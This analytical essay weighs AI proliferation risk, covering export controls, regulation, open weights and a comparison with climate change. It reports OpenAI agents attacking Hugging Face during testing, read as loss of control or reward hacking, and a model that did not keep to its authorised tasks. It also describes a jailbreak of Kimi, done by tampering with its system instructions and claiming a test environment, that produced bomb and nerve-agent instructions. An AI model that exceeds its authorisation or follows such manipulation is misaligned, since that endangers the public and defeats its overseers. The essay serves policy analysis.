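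Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that each agent demand stronger evidence when others could also act. If agents think good and bad actions equally likely beforehand, and the actions' values vary as widely as the agents' errors, each of four agents should act only when its estimate is above 1. But developers can read the same safety tests, so their errors are not fully independent. If their errors were identical, the risk would stay at 16 per cent however many developers there were. Developers also profit from releases, whereas the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good. The curse can also block useful releases if any one party can veto them, because the most pessimistic judgement then prevails.

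### Time to adapt, or resilience

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, rejects nonproliferation as the main answer to misuse. As building a given model gets cheaper, governments would have to watch ever more people to keep it from spreading. She proposes preparing defences in the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer.

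A buffer lets society lower p before n rises. Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the defence. The recent lag of four to seven months is plenty of time to fix a flaw in a web browser, but too short to develop a new vaccine. Even the first authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further and makes resilience the goal. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and leaves society dependent on a few developers, whose failure would affect everyone. They also doubt that a model can reliably detect misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can scan for suspicious links and a bank can block a strange payment, whichever model the fraudster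 used.

Resilience is most convincing as a response to attacks that people can survive and learn from. A society can tolerate many frauds while banks adapt, but it can't learn in the same way from an event that kills a tenth of humanity, so Bostrom thinks some protective systems would have to exist before the dangerous invention. He also recommends narrower measures, so the two sides agree more than you would think from their slogans. They mostly disagree about whether an invention that no later defence could contain is likely enough to justify restricting access in advance.

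### Attack and defence

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. If a software company runs the best available model on its own code and fixes every flaw the model finds, an attacker with the same model has nothing left to discover. The company has to fix each flaw only once, and every customer can install the repair. This favours defenders, provided they get the model first and customers install the updates. Hospitals and factories with old equipment often can't install them, and an attacker needs only one opening. More attackers with good models could therefore do a lot of damage during the transition, even if software ends up safer than before.

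Defenders in biology can't distribute a fix so easily. They have to manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people, while an attacker needs only one successful pathogen. But an attacker has to obtain materials and do physical work, which gives defenders chances to stop the attack. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people wouldn't own the machines themselves. That kind of control would still work if everyone had the same AI model.

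The fourth premise is therefore stronger for biology than for cyberattacks if AI can overcome the physical obstacles, and weaker if it can't.

### The Belfer pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and ask what caused it. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They describe two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

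The Belfer threshold for a major event is the same as for a critical incident, so an attack with just over 50 deaths would meet it. Bostrom's 15 per cent of humanity is more than 20 million times as many people. An attack that met the Belfer threshold would be terrible and would support the premise at that scale, but would be little evidence that civilisation was in danger.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper predicted that a major event would probably be biological, chemical or cyber, and would probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. Developers of closed models can combine refusal training, filters and user monitoring, which Casper considers very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfect. Someone with an open model can train away its refusals for a few thousand dollars at most. *AI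 Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that many developers of open models include few significant safeguards in the first place.

The prediction about models would be wrong if the first major attack relied on a well-safeguarded closed model. A fair test requires someone to judge the safeguards before the attack, because afterwards any model that helped will look poorly safeguarded. The category of poorly safeguarded models may also turn out to be broad. Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, reports that four leading closed models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) all produced viable attack plans, including plans for bombings, for investigators from the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026.

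The pre-mortem's three kinds of attack do not include bombings. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. This fits what is known about terrorists' preferences. The first AI-assisted attack to kill more than 50 people could well involve explosives.

Casper was less exact about timing. He told the Gazette that "something's eventually going to happen", which a year without an incident couldn't disprove, and that credible risks may be months or a year or two away, if they aren't already here. He also said an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. That claim is easier to check, but it is about what a model can do, and a model's availability doesn't mean terrorists will use it. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked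 AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism had found tens of thousands of listings for uncensored models. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group had found no evidence of terrorists using the models.

### Loss of control

Wider access to AI creates more opportunities for misuse, because misuse requires a person with bad intentions. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. This danger may appear first in the most capable systems, while only the few companies that build them have copies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a ban on open-weight models would not have prevented the attack.

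Suppose that five leading developers each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic loss of control, while 10,000 holders of weaker models each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic misuse. The total yearly risk is then 4.9 per cent from the developers and 1.0 per cent from the other holders. Taking the weaker models away from all 10,000 would remove less than a fifth of the combined risk. If each holder's chance of catastrophic misuse were 1 in 10,000 instead, those holders would be by far the larger danger. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the best policy depends on which danger is greater.

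The number of developers can still matter for loss of control. A company that fears being overtaken may test its models less carefully, so each new competitor could raise p for the others. Dangerous systems could also spread later, when someone without a leading company's precautions runs an open model of similar ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) allows for both cases by dividing loss-of-control scenarios into those with concentrated access and those with diffuse access.

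The Astral Codex Ten essay expresses hope that closed models will give people time to prepare before open models catch up. This assumes that the leading companies have learned to control their closed models, and the lag offers no protection if they lose control first. The essay accepts that its strategy for misuse, which is to wait for a small disaster, would be a mistake with a superintelligent system, because such a system would try to hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

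### The danger of too few holders

Restricting access leaves powerful AI with a few companies and governments. Astral Codex Ten values open-weight models because their users own them and don't need a company's permission to use them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. It also argues that American rules penalising open models would favour closed systems at home and give up leadership in open models to other countries.

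Concentrated power could itself be catastrophic. Bales uses Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent dystopian dictatorship, and urges people who worry about AI takeover to take extreme concentration of power seriously too. A government with far better AI than anyone else could watch its citizens more closely and rule with fewer people's cooperation. The formula above misses this risk because it assumes that each holder's chance of causing harm doesn't depend on the others' capabilities. If rivals keep a powerful holder in check, reducing n can raise p for those who remain.

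Bostrom's remedy for the most dangerous inventions raises the same problem. He considers real-time surveillance of the whole world, and whoever ran it would have extraordinary power over everyone else. Monitoring DNA synthesis would concentrate much less power than restricting general-purpose AI, because it controls only one step towards one kind of weapon and many people could still have the models.

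## What checks the spread

AI developers face some restraints, but the spread of copies of their models is largely unchecked. American export law keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China, at least officially, and the largest developers have legal duties in Europe and California. But no law can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. The table lists the main restraints as of early December 2026, sorted by the kind of proliferation they slow.

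| Restraint | Whom it slows | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Builders and large-scale users in China | Yes, with gaps |
| EU AI Act | Builders that offer models in the EU, slightly | Yes |
| California and New York laws | Large builders, slightly | Yes, New York's from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Nobody directly | No |
| US-China talks | Nobody so far | No |
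| Developers' pauses | The builder that pauses | No |
| Developers' bans and filters | Users of closed models | No, but companies enforce them |

### Chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that no replacement came until November 2026. In the meantime, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in countries such as Singapore.

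Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented chips abroad supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22 per cent. If these estimates are right, nearly half of China's AI computing power came through channels that the export controls did not cover or failed to block.

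Washington also approves some sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Reuters reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If each chip matched an H100, that would be about 11 times the estimated size of Huawei's Horinger data centre. But approved shipments may not all be delivered. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips.

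The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the renting of AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, and data centres with large Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

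Chip controls are much better at keeping a developer from setting records than at keeping it from following closely behind. A developer limited to 750 chips, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need 53 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. It could do the training computation for Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that matched Grok 4's score, in about seven and a half months.

How much the rule slows China depends on enforcement. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, according to Mint, and the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026. When one of them checked a warehouse in South-East Asia, staff showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. Prosecutors say the real servers had gone to China. Data centres that lose their Chinese customers may now find smuggling more profitable. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for shops and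 social media, which companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance run alongside their AI research.

The legal basis for restricting remote access is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS had lobbied Congress for a law giving it this authority. A data centre operator could argue in court that BIS still lacks that authority.

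If the rule worked perfectly, China would lose all its rented compute. Growth at the world's rate of 2.5x a year would make up that 24 per cent loss in under four months. Ending smuggling as well would raise the loss to 46 per cent, which would take about eight months to make up. The lasting damage would come from slower growth afterwards, since Chinese developers would then depend on licensed imports and on domestic chips that are still scarce.

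### Duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company earning $30 billion a year, as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026, could be fined up to $900 million. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are exempt for now.

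California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines by the same casualty and damage thresholds as a critical incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

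A developer that meets these duties may train and release as many models as it likes. The laws could make accidents rarer and help outsiders notice them, so they are more relevant to the fourth premise, about harm, than to the fifth. They probably have little effect on the number of developers, because a company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford a compliance department.

### Thresholds that go out of date

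More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year. About 30 were above the EU's threshold in early 2025, and perhaps 165 will be by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning warn that a regulator who underestimates this growth may have too few staff to apply the rules, or may burden far more developers than it intended. They add that the number of models above the threshold will differ from the number the law covers. The EU doesn't regulate a model that a Chinese company offers only in China, for example, but it might regulate a company that substantially modifies someone else's model.

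The EU's threshold also misses more of the models it was meant to catch. Kimi K2.5 falls below it even though it scores as well as a model trained with 50 times the threshold's compute. The threshold would have to rise fivefold a year to track the largest training runs, but fall three- to sixfold a year to track a fixed level of danger, because training is getting more efficient. After two years, a threshold that began at 1e25 would be 2.5e26 on the first approach and roughly 3e23 to 1e24 on the second.

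Kumar and Manning propose instead defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, which would keep the number of regulated models at around 15 a year. But older models would drop out of regulation while they were still as dangerous as before. The EU gives the Commission discretion to move the threshold in either direction and to designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. These powers deal with the Kimi problem only if officials test models they have no automatic reason to look at.

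### An accord and a hotline

The US government prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Vice President JD Vance made clear when the White House presented its accord with the industry on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

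Most of the accord had yet to take effect by early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They are a sensible response to the Hugging Face attack, but they don't reduce the number of builders or holders, and no Chinese developer has signed the accord.

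A June executive order could help defenders a little more. It asks developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Open-weight models take four to seven months to match closed ones, so an extra month of warning is useful, though the draft's 90 days would have been better.

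The talks with China have produced less. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

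A working hotline could still prevent a disaster if one country's runaway agents broke into the other's power grid and the break-in looked like a deliberate attack. It would not limit how many people have such agents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

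### Pauses that ended and one that is unclear

Developers briefly slowed their own work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models and told reporters it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

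The August pauses ended within weeks. The end of the September pause is harder to date, but Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so a new version soon followed the one that was dropped. The same test included Anthropic's Fable 5.2, only two months after Fable 5.1. The pauses delayed particular models but don't appear to have measurably slowed the frontier.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more lasting measures: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other governments. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to train more slowly, and two months later METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

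In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang hadn't suggested Meta would slow down, Common Dreams reported. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the government to negotiate with China to make the halt international. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and ban superintelligence outright. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump has told the companies that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NDTV.

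Trump's objection has some merit when a pause is partial. If only the closed American developers stopped for six months, open-weight developers improving at their usual rate would make up 7 of the 8 ECI points by which they trail. New capabilities would then become widely available almost as soon as they first appeared. The open-weight developers might also slow down, because they would have no new closed models to distil, but a pause meant to limit proliferation would still need them to take part.

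### The fight over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging governments not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News reports that they accepted the models have "real and distinct risks" but argued that, to detect and simulate attacks, defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. They also expected openness to help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei replied within days that he doubted open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought it "at least as likely" that they make it harder.

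Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells the chips that people run open models on, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. The letter's best evidence is that Hugging Face needed open models to investigate its attackers because closed ones refused to help. A developer of closed models could solve that problem by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, though the defenders would have to know in advance that they'd need it.

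Amodei's argument about safeguards is the stronger one. Mindgard, a security company, jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 by tampering with its system instructions and telling it that it was in a test environment. Within a week, the model had produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents, and had written the instructions for a second assistant with even fewer limits. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot and got no reply. Even if Moonshot fixes the flaw in its next release, the copies people already have will still contain it.

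Regulators have the same difficulty. They can control a closed model through the company that runs it, but if the Commission orders a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, private copies will keep working. Regulators therefore have to act before the model is published, and for many of the strongest open models that means persuading Chinese companies or the Chinese government.

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the Biden rule of January 2025, which required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 1e26 operations. The rule never applied to open weights, and nobody enforced it. The November 2026 rule that tightened chip controls also abolished the export category for model weights.

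## How climate risk grows, compared with AI trends

The sixth premise compares the threat from AI with climate change. Climate change is not currently growing exponentially, though people who make this comparison often suggest that both are. Emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) have almost levelled off, and the planet is warming at a fairly steady rate. The danger comes from CO2 building up in the air for as long as people emit it, and from damage rising faster than temperature.

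### From a tonne of CO2 to a degree of warming

People emit CO2 mainly by burning coal, oil and gas and by clearing forests. Plants, soils and oceans absorbed 49 per cent of it over the past decade, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency of an annual international study. The rest stays in the air, so the concentration keeps rising even when emissions don't. CSIRO gives projected emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. If 51 per cent of that stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by nearly 3 parts per million (ppm). The projected rise is smaller, at 2.2 ppm, because the amount the land absorbs varies from year to year. That would bring the concentration to 427.7 ppm, 54 per cent above the pre-industrial level.

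CO2 in the air traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less than the one before, so going from 280 to 560 ppm has about the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120. But the oceans also become less effective at taking up carbon and heat as they absorb more of both, which pushes temperatures the other way. These effects roughly cancel, which makes warming nearly proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, estimated the relation in *Climate Change 2021* (2021):

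warming ≈ 0.45°C × CO2 emitted / 1,000 billion tonnes

The likely range is 0.27 to 0.63°C. One year of emissions at about 40 billion tonnes therefore adds 0.45 × 40 / 1,000 = 0.018°C, with a range of 0.011 to 0.025°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five years of emissions, or about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The IPCC's relation gives 0.09°C for the same emissions.

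The relation covers only CO2, and other gases such as methane add to the warming. CSIRO reports that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches 1.5°C, and 1,035 billion before it reaches 2°C. The half degree between them corresponds to 885 billion tonnes, or 0.56°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. This is higher than 0.45°C because CSIRO's figures also account for the other gases.

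### Emissions have almost stopped growing

Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent in the decade before. At 0.3 per cent, they would take 231 years to double, while the compute used in the largest AI training runs has doubled every 5.2 months. Fossil emissions alone grew faster, by 0.9 per cent a year according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026), but falling emissions from land use offset much of the increase. "Exponential" fits better over a longer period, as fossil emissions rose from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to 38 billion in 2026, doubling about every 32 years.

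UNEP counts all greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. On this measure, Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, and average growth of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. UNEP thinks it is too soon to say that emissions are peaking. Fossil CO2 emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, which would be the first fall since the pandemic year of 2020, but the uncertainty range is from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. The war in Iran pushed up the price of oil, and Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, expects emissions to rebound when the shortage ends.

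Temperatures keep rising even when emissions stay flat. The table applies the IPCC's relation to four hypothetical paths for CO2. Each starts from the roughly 1.4°C of warming to date reported in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

| CO2 emissions after 2026 | Emitted by 2100 (billion tonnes) | Added warming | Total warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall steadily to zero by 2050 | 520 | 0.2°C | 1.6°C |
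| Stay at 43.3 billion tonnes a year | 3,200 | 1.4°C | 2.8°C |
| Grow 0.3% a year | 3,600 | 1.6°C | 3.0°C |
| Grow 1.7% a year | 6,300 | 2.8°C | 4.2°C |

With constant emissions, the temperature rises at a constant rate. It stops rising only when emissions fall to about zero, so a country that holds its emissions steady keeps adding to the warming at the same rate.

### Why projections of both 2.6°C and 2.8°C are in circulation

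In October 2026, UNEP projected that warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 if governments kept their current policies, and 2.6°C if they also carried out their latest climate pledges in full. If they met their additional net-zero targets as well, it would reach about 2.1°C.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment from November, projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, up from 2.6°C a year earlier. Some articles that give 2.6°C mean current policies and others mean pledges. The difference between Climate Action Tracker's 2.7°C and UNEP's 2.8°C is small and may be partly statistical, because UNEP usually quotes the level that the world has a 66 per cent chance of staying below, whereas Climate Action Tracker gives a median.

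Projections of warming under existing policies were close to 4°C before the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which nearly every country promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances* reports that Climate Action Tracker's projections fell by almost a degree in the five years after Paris and then stalled. The table above helps explain the change, since emissions that grow 1.7 per cent a year lead to about 4°C, while nearly flat emissions lead to about 3°C. Since Paris, renewable electricity capacity has also grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

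Small year-to-year changes mean less. UNEP lowered its projection for current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in 2025, but the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method. In 2026, the projection for pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. NDTV reports that this was because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and researchers had revised their estimates of past emissions upwards.

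### Damage rises faster than temperature

Much of the damage from climate change comes from extremes, and a small shift in the average makes extremes far more common. Suppose summer temperatures in a city follow a normal distribution, and people start dying in large numbers when a summer is three standard deviations hotter than average. A summer that hot happens about once in 740 years. If the climate warms by one standard deviation, it happens about once in 44 years, and if the climate warms by two, about once in six. Two equal steps of warming make deadly summers more than a hundred times as frequent.

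Floods follow a similar pattern, because a sea wall works only until the water rises above it. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports a projection that a sea-level rise of only 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific.

Climate Action Tracker counts more than 50,000 deaths in Europe among the climate impacts of the summer of 2026. Hot summers killed people before the climate changed, so warming didn't cause all of these deaths. But even if it caused only one in 100, that would be more than 500 deaths in one region in one season, and nothing in the record of AI incidents is comparable.

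Some parts of the climate system may also have tipping points, levels of warming beyond which a change continues even if the temperature stops rising. Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade* reports that the Earth is already too warm for most tropical coral reefs to survive, and that ice sheets and the Amazon rainforest could suffer severe and lasting changes below 2°C. Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds are. Crossing one would commit later generations to the result, though it might not look like a sudden disaster, since a large ice sheet takes centuries or longer to melt.

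Warming can also cause more warming by weakening the ability of land and oceans to absorb CO2, which leaves more of the gas in the air. Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) attributes 8 per cent of the rise in CO2 concentration since 1960 to this effect. The rise has therefore been about 1.09 times (1 / 0.92) what it would have been without the feedback. That is a serious addition to the problem, but far from the explosive growth predicted in the Vote Climate One article if positive feedback goes unchecked. Thawing permafrost and dying forests could make the feedback stronger.

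### No such relation for AI

An equivalent formula for AI would give the expected harm per 1e25 FLOP of training compute. Nobody has such a formula, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive one from the trends. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet the same amount whoever emits it and for whatever purpose, but the effect of 1e25 FLOP depends on what the developer trains, who can use the model and what defences other people have.

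Compute only loosely determines capability, as the comparison of Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 showed, and there is no data on how capability leads to catastrophe. Frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, yet no AI event outside warfare appears to have qualified as a critical incident in 2026. This record is equally consistent with harm staying at zero indefinitely and with harm rising steeply once models cross some unknown threshold.

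People who accept the comparison can fairly answer that climate scientists also warned of harm before there was much of it to measure. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. Today's estimates are lower, but he was right that the planet would warm. He could calculate this because physicists had already measured how CO2 absorbs heat. AI researchers have plausible accounts of how a catastrophe might happen, but no measured law from which to calculate its size or date.

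In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue that any rational estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) destroys humanity should be tiny, because nobody can say how to build it and unknown bottlenecks may stand in the way. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That doesn't follow from their premises. Not knowing how to build AGI is a reason for a wide range of estimates, and a tiny estimate would require some positive reason to think AGI can't be built. Developers have also trained many skills into models without knowing how to program those skills by hand.

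They are more persuasive about the Hugging Face attack. In their view, OpenAI's agents were reward hacking (completing a task in a way the designers didn't intend) rather than rebelling, after OpenAI had removed many safeguards and supervised them poorly. That explanation rightly puts the responsibility on OpenAI, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because agents can do harm without intending to, just as a flood can.

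### AI's own emissions

One harm from AI can be measured as warming, because generating its electricity emits CO2. Stanford's 2026 report put the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. Running at full power for a year, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours, a little under 1 per cent of the electricity the world generated in 2025. At roughly the world average of 0.45 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity would emit 0.12 billion tonnes, or 0.3 per cent of global CO2 emissions. By the warming relation, that year's emissions would add about 0.00005°C.

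Hattiangadi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will account for 3 per cent of global energy consumption by 2030, and they expect fossil fuels to meet most of the extra demand. That share is plausible for electricity but much too high for all energy, since most of the world's energy use is not electric. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), projected that data centres of all kinds would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity. If coal supplied all of that, at about a kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the emissions would be about 0.95 billion tonnes a year, roughly what Japan emits from fossil fuels. Those emissions would warm the planet by 0.0004°C a year. AI could therefore bring a climate tipping point closer, as Hattiangadi and colleagues fear, but by very little.

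The effect would be much larger if AI's growth continued well past 2030. Five years of 2.5-fold annual growth in compute supply would require almost 700 gigawatts. At the current carbon intensity of the world's electricity, generating that power would emit 2.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, nearly as much as India's fossil emissions. Whether this happens depends on the same investors and chip factories that drive the compute trend.

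Fast growth in electricity demand can also raise one country's emissions before it shows up in global totals. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, and NDTV attributes this to higher electricity demand and a revival of coal power. Data centres were part of that demand. But CSIRO attributes the coal revival to cold weather and expensive natural gas, so AI explains only part of the increase.

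### Speed, permanence and remedies

| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the main driver | CO2 emissions: 0.3% a year | Largest training runs: about fivefold a year until 2025 |
| Link from driver to harm | Measured as far as warming, less certain for damage | No measured relation |
| Harm so far | Deaths, lost reefs and costly disasters | Crime, fraud and break-ins, with no known catastrophe |
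| Reversibility | Very slow at best | Companies can withdraw closed models but not published weights |
| Time to respond | Decades | Months to a few years |
| Remedies | Tested, but governments use them too slowly | Good for some misuse, unproven for loss of control |
| International agreement | Paris Agreement, without the United States | Talks only |

AI's speed is the best argument for treating it as the more urgent problem. If governments waited two years to act on climate change, the world would emit another 87 billion tonnes of CO2 and warm by about 0.04°C more, which would do definite and lasting harm. If AI trends continued over the same two years, the largest training run would become 25 times bigger and open-weight developers would catch up with closed models at least three times. Waiting that long to act on AI could do no harm or enormous harm.

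Remedies for AI can also be faster. A software company can repair a flaw in days, and OpenAI stopped a training run within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Governments have more time to respond to climate change, but their policies take longer to work because power stations and steel plants last for decades. Decisions that governments make in 2026 will still affect emissions in the 2060s.

Neither climate change nor AI proliferation is fully reversible. In UNEP's most ambitious remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air and storing it permanently. That is more than seven years of current emissions, but removing it would lower the temperature by only about 0.14°C, based on the IPCC's relation. UNEP is not sure that removal on this scale is possible. Species that die out during the overshoot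 won't come back when the temperature falls. Similarly, AI companies can't recall published model weights or undo a death.

Remedies for climate change have a better track record than remedies for AI proliferation. CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly cut their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, compared with 22 in the decade before. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2025, almost a quarter of what people emitted that year. LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* reports that clean sources also met all of the growth in global power demand in 2025.

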